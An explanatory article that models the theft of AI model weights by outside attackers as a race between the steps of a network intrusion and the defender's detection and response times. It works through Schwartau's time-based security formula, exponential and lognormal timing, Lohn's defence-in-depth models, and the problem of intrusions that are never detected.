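# Theft of AI model weights as a race between the attacker and detection and response

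## The race between a theft and the response

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training and stored in files, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the files can run the model. A thief might get them by bribing an engineer or walking off with a disk, but the theft most resembles a race when an attacker breaks in over a network and sends the files out the same way. The attacker has to complete several steps, and the defender has to notice and stop the intrusion before the last one is finished.

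Thieves want model weights because a model costs far more to make than to run. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words). Thieves avoid the computing, data and research needed to develop a model. They need only hardware to run it and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, which makes theft a national security problem as well as a commercial one.

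There is plenty of demand for the capabilities of frontier models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse China-based AI companies of distilling leading American models, which means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them. Distillation is not weight theft, since the distiller never obtains the weights. A thief with the weights has the original model, whereas distilled models typically fall well short of it, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

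How well the leading developers could resist theft by a government is disputed. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, which put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for weight security. Level 3 keeps out cybercriminals but not skilled hackers working for a state. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its safeguards do not cover nation-state attackers with novel chains of exploits. If safeguards cannot keep an attacker out, the defence depends on how long the theft takes and how soon someone stops it.

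### What the thief has to finish, and by when

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that could help an attacker steal weights. The attacker must reach the weights, gain access to them and get them out. In a remote theft, the attacker might enter through an unpatched program or with a stolen password, acquire the permissions of a more trusted user, find a server that holds the weights, and copy the files to an outside machine. Each such step is a stage, and N is the number of stages. Some attackers will need only three stages, while others will need a dozen.

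The last stage, copying the weights, is unusual because half of a model's weights is worth much less than half of the model, whereas a thief of customer records can succeed by taking only a few thousand of them. In their account of this stage, Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one, and they count the attack as a failure if the defender detects it before the copy is complete.

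Three times settle the outcome. The attack time, T_A, runs from the start of the intrusion to the completion of the last stage. The detection time, T_D, runs from the same start until the defender recognises the intrusion. The response time, T_R, runs from detection to containment, the point at which the attacker can make no further progress, for instance because the defender has cut the server's outside connection. Containment can come long before anyone has cleaned up the damage or worked out how the attacker got in. The theft succeeds if

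T_A < T_D + T_R.

A theft can succeed even after the defender has noticed it. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with a real case of a slow response. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked his own plane and told ground control, which ended any delay in detection. He flew to Geneva and landed at 6:02 in the morning without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8 on weekdays.

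Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts by speed. If thousands of compromised servers each send out a small fraction of the weights at once, the copy may be complete before anyone can intervene. A leak over days or weeks gives an incident-response team time to act. If the theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief can assemble it. A response team therefore matters most for thefts that take days or weeks, and much of the defender's work consists of slowing faster thefts to that pace.

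### Schwartau's time-based security

The comparison of these times is older than any concern about AI. The security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set it out as a practical measure of computer security. He presented the model at the hacker conference DEF CON in August of that year and followed it with a book, *Time Based Security*, in 1999. In a later column for Times Higher Education he traced the idea to a cold afternoon in Warsaw, when his hosts were five hours late and he and a colleague worked it out on bar napkins. His complaint was that the industry built walls whose strength nobody could measure. Time, by contrast, anyone can measure. His formula is

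P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react to it. If the inequality holds, the system is secure. P is the attack time T_A seen from the defender's side, so the thief's condition for success is Schwartau's formula turned round. Engineers who guard nuclear material make much the same comparison.

Schwartau explains the formula with a jewellery store. The plate-glass window offers no protection, since one hammer blow breaks it, so P = 0. Sensors register the blow within about a second, so D = 1. The alarm then takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and 20 more to send a car, which arrives in one to four minutes. The robbers plan for the quickest case, so R = 120 seconds. Schwartau calls D + R, here 121 seconds, the exposure time, E, and the owner needs to know how much jewellery a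 robber can grab in that time. If the jewellery were in a safe that took ten minutes to cut open, P would be 600 seconds, and the police would arrive before the robbers got in. Vault makers rate their vaults by how long a torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the metal.

Schwartau applies the same sum to a computer network. An intrusion detector raises the alarm in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to get to a place where he can act, and the fix takes another 2. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and a detector twice as fast would cut it by only 5 seconds. Schwartau thought reaction was the most critical part of the scheme and that everybody overlooked it. His numbers support this, though he chose them, and real detection is rarely so quick.

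Two things change when the target is a set of weights. First, T_A has a minimum even if every earlier stage takes no time, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes and a link of limited capacity takes a calculable minimum time to carry them. Schwartau set P to zero for networks in general because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold, but that is too pessimistic here. Second, a thief of weights gains little until the copy is nearly complete, whereas a robber's haul grows with every second of exposure. A shorter exposure always helps the jeweller a bit, but responding an hour sooner helps the AI developer only if it means containment happens before the theft would have finished instead of after.

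### Why fixed times are not enough

Schwartau's formula uses a single number for each time, and teachers of security still use it in that form. Peer to Peer (2025), a legal-technology magazine, illustrates it with a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police and whose police take five to respond. Real times vary too much to be represented by single numbers. In a public database of security breaches, Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time. The mean time to discovery was 198 days. The shortest was 10 hours and the longest was 6 years, though they suspect that the 6-year entry has the wrong date for the intrusion. About 72% of the incidents fell below the mean because a few very long ones raised it.

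Suppose a theft takes 20 days. If the formula uses the mean of 198 days, the thief always succeeds. But the victims in the database discovered about 23% of the intrusions within 20 days, so using the mean hides a real chance of failure. These intrusions are only a small share of publicly disclosed breaches, so 23% is not a reliable estimate of the risk that a thief of weights would run.

Once the times are random, the defender can only ask how probable it is that the inequality holds. Statistics has standard terms for this. Suppose a driver leaves a car at an expired meter, and in any minute a traffic warden has a 2% chance of turning up, given that none has turned up yet. That 2% per minute is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened so far. The survival probability is the chance that the event has still not happened after a given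 time. Here it is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of minutes, which comes to 82% after ten minutes and 55% after thirty. The hazard rate can change over time. If the warden walked down the street a moment ago, it is low now and will rise.

The driver may also return before the warden writes a ticket. The return and the ticket are competing risks, meaning that either could end the episode and only the first to happen is observed. A driver who returns after four minutes never learns when the warden would have come. The evidence on intrusions is incomplete in the same way. When a defender contains an intrusion early, nobody finds out how long the complete theft would have taken, and a theft that nobody discovers has no recorded detection time.

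Brown and colleagues use the simplest version of this for the copying stage. They assume a fixed probability p of detection per day, so a copy lasting T days escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 1%, a 10-day copy would escape detection about 90% of the time and a 100-day copy about 37%. They also assume that detection ends the theft immediately, which sets T_R to zero and somewhat overstates the defender's chances.

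Security teams usually report averages instead. The mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average of T_D, and the mean time to respond (MTTR) is here the average of T_R. Some organisations use MTTR for the mean time to full repair or recovery, which ends later than containment. Starting points also differ. In the database that Farhang and Grossklags used, "time to containment" runs from the first compromise, so it corresponds to T_D + T_R.

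Even when the terms are clearly defined, average detection and response times do not determine the odds of stopping a theft. For example, suppose two defenders each have an MTTD of 8 days and always take 2 days to respond. One detects every intrusion on day 8, while the other detects half on day 1 and half on day 15.

| | Containment | Theft lasting 5 days | Theft lasting 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
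| First defender | Day 10 | Always succeeds | Always fails |
| Second defender | Day 3 or day 17, equally often | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds half the time |

The two defenders have the same MTTD and MTTR, but the erratic one does better against the quick thief and worse against the slow one. Neither is better in general, and a developer who knows only its MTTD and MTTR does not know its chances against either thief.

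### Steps that block and steps that delay

The attacker's side of the race has a similar ambiguity, because a step can be hard in two ways. It may stop some attackers outright. For example, a server with no connection to any outside network blocks everyone who cannot get a person or a device into the building. Or it may only take time, as when an attacker has to search thousands of machines for the one that holds the weights. Only a step that takes time adds to T_A in a way that gives defenders longer to detect and respond. A step that blocks an attacker ends the race before detection matters, but it does not slow an attacker who can get past it.

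RAND asked experts to score how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors is for five grades of attacker. The experts judged eight of them probably infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which include state operations. A defence that closed off the other 30 would block the weaker attackers, but a state could still try these eight.

The scores describe a single operation, and RAND adds that the chance of at least one success is higher across many attempts. Suppose experts put the chance of getting past some step at 10%. That might mean that one attacker in ten has the necessary tool, and the other nine will fail however often they try. It might instead mean that any attacker succeeds on one try in ten, perhaps because the method depends on an employee opening the wrong attachment. In that case, ten independent tries have a 65% chance of at least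 one success, and at one try a week the step delays the attacker by ten weeks on average instead of blocking them. Most cases fall between these two, since the attacker also learns something from a failed attempt about whether to continue.

If the defender is watching, each retry risks containment. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of ending in containment, and the attacker otherwise tries again, the attacker eventually succeeds two times in three, compared with one in ten for a single try. Doubling the chance of containment to 10% per try lowers the attacker's overall chance of success to one in two, even though the step itself is just as hard as before.

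## Formulas for the race when all rates are constant

The simplest way to make the times in the race random is to give every event a constant hazard rate. The thief's chance of finishing the current stage in any given hour, and the defender's chance of noticing the intrusion, then stay the same whatever has happened before. Three numbers describe the race: the stage rate μ, the detection rate λ and the response rate ρ. Each is one divided by the matching mean time, so if the MTTD is 10 days, λ is 0.1 per day.

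A waiting time with a constant hazard λ follows the exponential distribution, so the probability that detection has not happened by time t is e^(−λt). With an MTTD of 10 days, the defender catches about 10% of intrusions within a day and half within 6.9 days, but about 5% go undetected for more than 30 days. The distribution is memoryless, so if an intruder has gone unnoticed for three weeks, the expected remaining time to detection is still 10 days. Real detection rates vary over time, which can change the odds considerably, but constant rates allow an exact solution with little more than multiplication.

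A theft with five stages that average 2 days each takes 10 days on average. If the defender also takes 10 days on average to detect an intrusion, Schwartau's formula, applied to the means, gives a tie.

### From one stage to five

Suppose first that the response is instant, so that detection ends the theft. During any stage, either the thief finishes it or the defender detects the intrusion. In a very short interval dt, the probabilities of these events are μdt and λdt. Their ratio never changes, so whenever one of them finally happens, the probability that it is the thief finishing the stage is

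a = μ/(μ + λ).

In the example, μ is 0.5 per day and λ is 0.1 per day, so a = 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. Because detection is memoryless, the days the thief has already spent inside do not change the odds of finishing the next stage undetected. The probability of finishing all N stages is therefore a^N, which for five stages is 0.833^5 = 0.402.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) reach the same formula by counting steps. Their defender leaves the network unattended for exponentially distributed periods, during which the attacker advances at a constant average rate. The number of steps the attacker completes before the defender returns follows a geometric distribution. If the attacker's rate is λ and the defender's rate of return is μ, the probability of at least n steps is (λ/(λ + μ))^n.

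Their paper also gives an example in which the defender can guard only one of four intermediate machines. An attacker who knows which one is guarded takes another route and reaches the target with probability 0.80. An attacker who has to guess succeeds with probability 0.60, averaged across the four possible placements. The detection rate λ therefore depends partly on what the attacker knows about the defender's sensors, and using a single value can obscure this difference.

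If each stage takes a fixed time τ instead, the thief gets through one stage undetected with probability e^(−λτ) and through N stages with probability

e^(−λτN).

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) uses this version. With five stages of exactly 2 days each, the attacker's probability of finishing before detection is e^(−1), or 0.368. This is lower than the 0.402 for stages of random length, although the average theft time is the same.

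A theft can include stages of both random and fixed length. Searching for the right server may take an hour or a week, while the copying time is predictable. The factor for the whole theft is the product of the factors for its stages. Four random stages averaging 2 days each and a copying stage of exactly 2 days give 0.833^4 × e^(−0.2), or 0.395.

### Why irregular stages help the thief

The difference between 0.402 and 0.368 arises because the curve e^(−λt) falls steeply at first and then flattens. A thief who always takes 10 days escapes detection with probability 0.368. If the theft instead takes either 5 or 15 days, with equal probability, the thief succeeds with probability 0.607 in the first case and 0.223 in the second, for an average of 0.415. This average is higher than 0.368 because finishing five days early raises the probability of success by 24 percentage points, while finishing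 five days late lowers it by only 14.

Such a curve is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Any spread in the attack time around a given mean therefore helps the thief, as long as the detection rate is constant and the response is instant.

Splitting the same 10 days into more stages reduces the spread of the total time, because long and short stages tend to cancel out. A theft with one random stage averaging 10 days succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.402 with five stages averaging 2 days each, and 0.377 with twenty stages averaging half a day each. As the number of stages grows, it approaches 0.368, the probability for fixed times.

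Unequal stages help the thief too. If one stage averages 6 days and the other four average 1 day each, the total still averages 10 days, but the probability of success rises to 0.427. A defender who knows only the total and assumes equal random stages will somewhat underestimate the risk.

### Adding the response

If response also has a constant rate ρ, a detected thief's chance of finishing any one stage before containment is

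c = μ/(μ + ρ).

The theft can now succeed in N + 1 ways. The thief may finish every stage undetected, with probability a^N. Otherwise, the defender detects the intrusion during some stage k. For that to happen, the thief must first complete k − 1 stages unnoticed, with probability a^(k−1), and then lose the race in stage k, with probability 1 − a. Stage k and everything after it remain to be done, which makes N − k + 1 stages to finish before containment. Adding up all the cases gives

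P(theft) = a^N + Σ a^(k−1) (1 − a) c^(N−k+1), with k running from 1 to N.

With a mean response of 1 day, c is one third, and the thief's probability of success rises from 0.402 to 0.446. About 85% of the increase comes from thefts that the defender detects in the last two stages. A thief detected in the first stage would have to complete five 2-day stages before a response that averages 1 day, and would succeed only 0.4% of the time.

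With a mean response time of 5 days, c is 0.714 and the thief succeeds with probability 0.618. Even a thief detected in the first stage steals the weights 19% of the time. Perfect detection could not reduce the probability of theft below 19%, since c^N is the probability of theft if the defender notices the intrusion the moment it begins.

The calculation can be repeated for stages of fixed length by asking how often detection and response together take longer than 10 days.

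| Mean response time | Theft succeeds, random stages | Theft succeeds, fixed stages |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| 1 day | 0.446 | 0.409 |
| 5 days | 0.618 | 0.600 |

The gap between the columns narrows when the response averages 5 days. Containment now requires two events in succession, so it rarely happens in the first few days. The curve, which was steepest at the start, now begins almost flat and becomes convex only after about 7 days. A theft that takes 3 days instead of 6 is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed.

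When λ and ρ differ, the sum simplifies to

P(theft) = (ρa^N − λc^N)/(ρ − λ).

Exchanging λ and ρ also exchanges a and c, and leaves the result unchanged, because only the sum T_D + T_R affects whether the thief succeeds. A defender who takes 10 days to detect the theft and 5 to respond therefore has the same chance of stopping it as one who takes 5 to detect and 10 to respond.

The thief's chance of success depends on how the total delay is split between detection and response, as well as on its mean. If detection averages 15 days and the response is instant, the thief in the example succeeds with probability 0.535. If detection averages 10 days and response 5, the probability is 0.618, and an even split of 7.5 days each gives 0.630. Two successive delays are seldom both very short, so the defender is less likely to contain a theft of average length in time to stop it.

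These formulas assume that the thief continues at the same pace after detection. A thief who notices the response might hurry, or might leave and come back later. The formulas also assume that the defender's delay does not depend on how fast the thief works.

### One stage with a fixed response time

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI models in defensive security work, treats the whole attack as a single stage but lets the response take a fixed time. In its notation, harm arrives at rate α, detection at rate γ, and mitigation takes a time m after detection. The defender prevents the harm with probability

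γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm).

The fraction is the probability that detection comes before the harm. The exponential is the probability that no harm then occurs during the response, which takes time m. The formula follows from multiplying the probability density of detection at time t, γe^(−γt), by the probability that no harm has occurred by the end of the response, e^(−α(t+m)), and integrating over t.

In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula, harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10 seconds. The defender prevents 83.3% of harms with no response delay, but only 45.7% with a delay of 30 seconds, even though detection is still five times as fast as the attack.

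As detection becomes instant, the fraction approaches 1 and the probability of prevention approaches e^(−αm). With a 30-second response, better detection therefore cannot raise the probability above 54.9%. Halving the response time to 15 seconds while keeping the 10-second detector would raise it to 61.7%.

If the response time M varies, the average of e^(−αM) over its possible values replaces the exponential. Because the exponential is convex, quick responses gain more than slow ones lose, so irregular timing helps the defender here, just as it helped the thief earlier. An exponentially distributed response time with a mean of 30 seconds prevents 52.1% of harms, compared with 45.7% for a response that always takes 30 seconds. The formula also assumes that mitigation always works once complete, and it omits any damage that the mitigation itself causes.

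Modeling a weight theft as a single stage can understate how well a defender could do with instant detection. If the defender notices the intrusion immediately and always needs 5 days to contain it, a thief whose theft is one exponentially distributed stage averaging 10 days succeeds 39% of the time. If the theft is instead five consecutive exponential stages averaging 2 days each, the thief succeeds only 11% of the time. The difference arises because the one-stage formula assumes that many thefts finish very quickly, which rarely happens when several steps must be completed in sequence. The chance of finishing within the first day is about one in ten with one stage and about one in 6,000 with five.

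Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, also use a one-stage race, but put the response after the attacker's success instead of before it. The attacker and defender both search for a vulnerability at constant rates. If the attacker finds it first, the compromise lasts until the defender repairs it, and the attacker earns a certain amount per unit of time. For a given level of attacker effort, faster repair shortens the compromise without making it less likely. It can also discourage the attacker from searching. In their model, the attacker does not search if the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of the exploit and falls with the cost of searching.

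That reasoning suits an attacker who needs continued access, such as one who exploits a flaw in an AI assistant. It does not apply to a finished theft of weights, because the thief keeps the copy after the developer repairs the breach. Only a response that arrives during the theft reduces what the thief gets. But in Majumdar and Chavan's model the attacker chooses how hard to try, which a fixed μ leaves out. When the defender gets better at finding vulnerabilities, an attacker who still thinks the prize is worthwhile may at first search harder.

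### Lohn's blockade and delay models

Lohn, then a researcher at RAND, wrote his 2019 paper about defence in depth, the practice of layering several imperfect defences. He distinguishes a blockade, in which at least one defence must stop each attacker, from a delay strategy, in which the defender must find the attacker before they get past the last defence.

For a blockade, let p be the probability that a given defence fails to stop an attacker. If the N defences fail independently, an attacker gets past all of them with probability p^N. With K independent attackers, the probability that at least one gets through is

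1 − (1 − p^N)^K.

Several weak defences can be strong in combination. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time would let at least one of five attackers through only about 0.1% of the time. The formula p^N has the same form as a^N, but it does not involve time.

The calculation depends heavily on the defences failing independently. An attacker with an administrator's password could get past several at once. Lohn allows for this with a factor f that multiplies the failure probability of every defence after the first. If f is 1.2, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time are about five times as likely to all fail as they would be if they were independent.

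#### Broken defences that stay discoverable

Lohn's first delay model assumes that every defence the attacker breaks leaves something for the defender to find. Let B be the number of defences broken at a given moment. The attacker needs a time τ_F to find the next defence and τ_B to break it. The defender needs τ_D to detect a broken defence and τ_R to repair it. B then changes at the rate

dB/dt = 1/(τ_F + τ_B) − B/(τ_D + τ_R).

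The attacker breaks defences at a steady pace, while repairs speed up as B grows, because more broken defences give the defender more to discover. B rises until the two terms are equal. Setting dB/dt to zero gives the steady state:

B = (τ_D + τ_R)/(τ_F + τ_B).

If the attacker takes 2 days to break each defence, and the defender takes 10 days to detect a broken one and 1 day to repair it, B levels off at 5.5. Starting from zero, B passes 5 after about 26 days, so five defences would all be broken by then. A defender with six defences would hold out because B never reaches 6, even though the defender takes five and a half times as long per defence as the attacker.

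On this basis, Lohn claims that defenders can be slower than attackers if they have more defences than the ratio of mean repair time to mean break time. The arithmetic is right, but it describes an average. If breaks and repairs happen at random with these mean times, the number of broken defences fluctuates around 5.5 and, given enough defences to break, would be eight or more about 19% of the time. A thief who needs all the defences down only once, and can keep trying indefinitely, will eventually get past any fixed number of them.

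In the model, the attacker can also stay after a discovery. The defender repairs the broken defence, and the attacker goes on to break another. An AI developer who found one compromised server would presumably look for the intruder, and might cut off access to the weights altogether. If one discovery ended the theft, the traces would help the defender much more. In the five-stage example, if the current stage and every defence already broken each add 0.1 per day to the detection rate, that rate rises from 0.1 in stage one to 0.5 in stage five, and the thief's probability of success falls from 0.402 to 0.103.

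#### Attackers who cover their tracks

A careful intruder may delete logs, install a backdoor and leave the earlier defences looking intact. The defender can then detect the intruder only during the current stage. This is Lohn's other delay model, which gives the formula e^(−λτN).

This formula depends on the product of the detection rate, the stage length and the number of stages, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. In the example, doubling one lowers the thief's probability of success from 0.368 to 0.135. When stage lengths are random, the effects are only approximately equal. Doubling the number of stages gives 0.162, and doubling either of the others gives 0.186.

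A slow defender can still win against an attacker who covers their tracks, but needs far more than six defences. If stage and detection times are random, averaging 2 days per stage and 10 days for detection, the defender needs 26 stages to hold the thief's chance of success to 1%. With 12 stages, the theft would still succeed 11% of the time. Lohn's claim holds in the sense that enough stages can always make up for slow detection, but a developer may not be able to put that many independent stages between an intruder and the weights.

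### Several attackers

Adding attackers weakens the claim much more in one of Lohn's models than in the other. In the model where broken defences stay discoverable, all the attackers work on the same set of defences, so K attackers break them K times as fast, and the number of defences needed grows in proportion. The defender who needed 6 against one attacker needs 28 against five and more than 275 against fifty. Lohn compares this to whack-a-mole and calls it untenable for organisations that face many threats, unless they can impose long delays and repair defences quickly.

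Attackers who cover their tracks must each get past every defence separately. If each succeeds with probability P, at least one of K independent attackers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^K. If each of five attackers has the 0.402 chance from the example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But each added stage reduces every attacker's chance by the same factor, so the number of stages needed to hold the combined chance constant grows only with the logarithm of K. Keeping it at about 40% would take 13 stages for five attackers, 26 for fifty and 38 for five hundred.

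Independence also matters here, but this time it helps the attackers. If they share tools and methods, a defence that stops one will probably stop the others. Lohn thinks such similarity is common because hackers form close communities, and that it makes large numbers of attackers less dangerous than the formula suggests.

AI may weaken that protection. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) notes that the many copies of a computer worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they all try the same thing. AI agents might each find their own way in. Lohn applies 1 − (1 − e^(−λτN))^K to this case and finds that about twenty defences can keep the chance of any breach to 0.1% against millions of attacks, and that not many more are needed against trillions.

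Those numbers are for λτ = 1, where the defender takes as long, on average, to detect an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one defence. In the five-stage example λτ is only 0.2, and a million independent attacks would require 104 defences. The number of defences required grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of attacks, but it starts from a level that depends on how quickly the defender detects intruders compared with how quickly the intruders complete a stage.

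If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, λτ does not change, and neither does the outcome of a single attack. But faster attackers can make more attempts in a year. Some stages will not speed up much. Lohn notes that phishing has to wait for people to respond and that files travel no faster than the network allows. Defenders can also slow an attack down on purpose, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

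*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example of equal speed-ups, in which software vulnerabilities arrive and remain until defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. Without AI, attackers in the example exploit 2.06 vulnerabilities per unit of time. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, this rate quadruples to 8.24. If only the attackers speed up, it rises to 13.23, more than six times the original rate.

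The number of attackers may also grow while a weakness stays open, as knowledge of it spreads. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, another queueing paper from 2026, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers vulnerabilities and the rate at which the defender patches them. Speeding up discovery or patching may achieve little if it is already the faster of the two. This condition is stricter than in Lohn's steady state, where enough defences can make up for any fixed difference in speed.

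Lohn models an attacker who keeps trying each defence until it breaks and then never has to break it again, unless the defender notices a failed attempt. In his example there are 15 defences, and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the current defence and a 5% chance of being detected. The attacker fails 19 times per defence on average. Lohn calculates that the chance of even one success among 100,000 such attackers is below 5%.

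To get that figure, he puts the average number of failures into the exponent, as if every attacker failed exactly 19 times at every defence. The actual number varies, and because the formula is convex, attackers who get through early raise the average chance of going undetected by more than those who fail many times lower it. Averaging over the possible numbers of failures raises the chance of slipping past a single defence from 0.38 to 0.51. With 15 defences, the chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds becomes about 99%. It takes 22 defences to bring that chance back below 5%.

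## How the spread of detection and response times changes the odds

The exponential formulas assume constant rates, so they need only the mean times. Lohn chose a constant detection rate for cases where there is no reason to think an attacker becomes easier or harder to detect over time. Often there is such a reason, because traces accumulate and make a long intrusion easier to find, or because the intruder learns what normal activity looks like and blends in. The detection rate then changes during the intrusion, and the mean times are no longer enough to determine the odds.

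Let S(t) be the probability that detection and response together take longer than t. A theft that takes exactly t succeeds with probability S(t). If the length of the theft is uncertain, its chance of success is the average of S over the possible attack times:

P(theft) = P(T_D + T_R > T_A) = E[S(T_A)].

E stands for the average. The last step assumes that the attack time is independent of the detection and response times, which is false if faster thefts are easier to detect.

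The mean delay restricts S(t) only loosely. If T_D + T_R averages m, then S(t) is at most m/t by Markov's inequality. With a mean of 10 days, a theft that takes 60 days has at most a one-in-six chance of success, whatever the distribution. If the theft takes less than 10 days, the chance could be anywhere from nearly zero to one.

### Two detection times with the same mean

A time has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose one defender's detection time is exponential with a mean of 10 days, and another's is lognormal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural-log scale. The second defender's median is only 3.2 days, because a few very long detection times raise the mean. If both defenders respond instantly, the probability of theft equals the probability that the attacker stays undetected long enough to finish.

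| Length of theft | Exponential detection | Lognormal detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.905 | 0.784 |
| 10 days | 0.368 | 0.227 |
| 60 days | 0.0025 | 0.026 |

A thief who needs between a few hours and about 24 days is more likely to succeed against the exponential defender. Beyond that, the lognormal defender is easier to beat, and a thief who needs 60 days is ten times as likely to succeed against it as against the exponential one. The lognormal detection rate peaks at about 27% per day within the first day, drops below the exponential defender's constant 10% after about eight days, and is under 3% by day 60. Detection might follow this pattern on a network whose sensors mostly detect the break-in and usually miss an intruder who is already inside.

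For slow thefts, the gap between the lognormal and exponential defenders shrinks when the length of the theft is also random. The five-stage theft averaging 10 days succeeds with probability 0.257 against the lognormal defender and 0.402 against the exponential one. If every stage took six times as long, the probabilities would be 0.037 and 0.019, which differ by a factor of two, compared with ten when the theft has a fixed length. Most of these successes come from thefts that happen to finish well before day 60.

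The MTTD is especially misleading about an intruder who is already inside. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains the underlying effect, the inspection paradox, with web-service outages. Outages in his example average just over an hour, but a customer who turns up at a random moment is more likely to land in a long one. The outages that customers run into average about six hours, of which half still lies ahead. For a time X, the average remaining wait is

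E[X²]/(2E[X]) = ½(E[X] + Var(X)/E[X]).

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and copies the weights to a server while an intruder is already in the network. If intrusions begin at a steady rate, the exponential defender will take another 10 days on average to detect the intruder, while the lognormal defender, with the same MTTD, will take another 47.

The detection rate can fall over time even if no individual intruder becomes harder to find, because the defender catches the clumsy ones early and those who remain are mostly careful. Suppose each intruder faces a constant detection rate, but half are clumsy, with a mean time to detection of 2 days, and half are careful, with a mean of 18. The overall mean is again 10 days, and the chances of remaining undetected after 1, 10 and 60 days are 0.776, 0.290 and 0.018, not far from the lognormal figures. A careful thief has a 3.6% chance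 of lasting 60 days, twice the overall figure. A developer worried about state attackers needs the curve for careful intruders, and may not be able to estimate it from past incidents involving ordinary criminals.

Tails can be much longer than in the lognormal example, where the mean is 3.1 times the median. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) found that the mean time to resolve 1,672 issues in Apache software projects was 10.7 times the median. Fixing software differs from containing an intruder, but both depend on people who have other work to do. With tails this long, one extreme case can change the mean more than a real improvement does. *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič), a Google report on production incidents, used simulations to show that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

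The lognormal is only a convenient choice. Brooker doubts that it fits recovery times well and would rather not assume any particular distribution. A developer could avoid assuming one by estimating S(t) as the share of past intrusions or realistic exercises in which containment took longer than t, but few developers will have enough cases to estimate the tail.

### Intrusions that nobody detects

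Suppose the defender would never notice a share q of intrusions, however long they lasted, perhaps because no sensor covers the route. The survival curve then levels off at q instead of falling to zero:

S(t) = q + (1 − q)S_u(t),

where S_u is the curve for the intrusions that the defender would eventually detect and contain. The thief's overall chance is q + (1 − q)P_u, where P_u is the chance of success in those cases. It cannot fall below q. For the five-stage theft with exponential detection and instant response, the probabilities are:

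| Mean detection time among detectable cases | No missed intrusions | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.522 |
| 5 days | 0.186 | 0.267 | 0.349 |
| 1 day | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.203 |

If a defender takes an average of 10 days to detect and respond to attacks and misses 20% of them, halving the average time reduces the risk of theft more than halving the share of attacks missed. Once the average is down to a day, faster detection would barely reduce the risk further, while halving the missed share would halve it.

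The reported MTTD does not reflect this, because it averages only detected intrusions. It can even fall when detection gets worse. If the defender in the earlier example stopped catching careful intruders, the MTTD would drop from 10 days to 2, while half of all intruders went undetected. The MTTD will also rise when a defender starts searching for old intrusions and finds some, even though detection has improved.

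Estimating q is difficult. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, describe two biases in records of how long incidents take to become public. Recent incidents appear in a database only if their delay was short, and a direct estimate gives zero probability to any delay longer than the longest one recorded. Their correction divides each month's count by the share of incidents expected to have become public by now. This helps with late reports but not with incidents that never become public, because those are never counted. Farhang and Grossklags acknowledge that defenders never detect some attacks, but they leave these attacks out of their game-theoretic model.

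The level at which the survival curve flattens is an unreliable estimate of q. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, warn against the same method in medicine, where that level is taken as the share of patients cured. They simulated patients whose hazard rate periodically fell close to zero but who would all eventually have the event, so the true cured share was zero. Standard tests confirmed a plateau both when follow-up ended between times 2 and 3 and when it ended between times 6 and 7. The fitted model put the cured share at about 55% with the shorter follow-up and about 25% with the longer one. A company that searches its network thoroughly once a quarter could produce the same pattern, with long flat stretches between searches.

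Putter and Andersen also show how a competing risk can look like immunity. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone-marrow transplants, a cure model suggested that older patients were somewhat more likely to be cured, but a competing-risks analysis showed that they were more likely to die before they could relapse. Similarly, thieves who finish quickly and leave could look undetectable even though the defender would have found them had they stayed.

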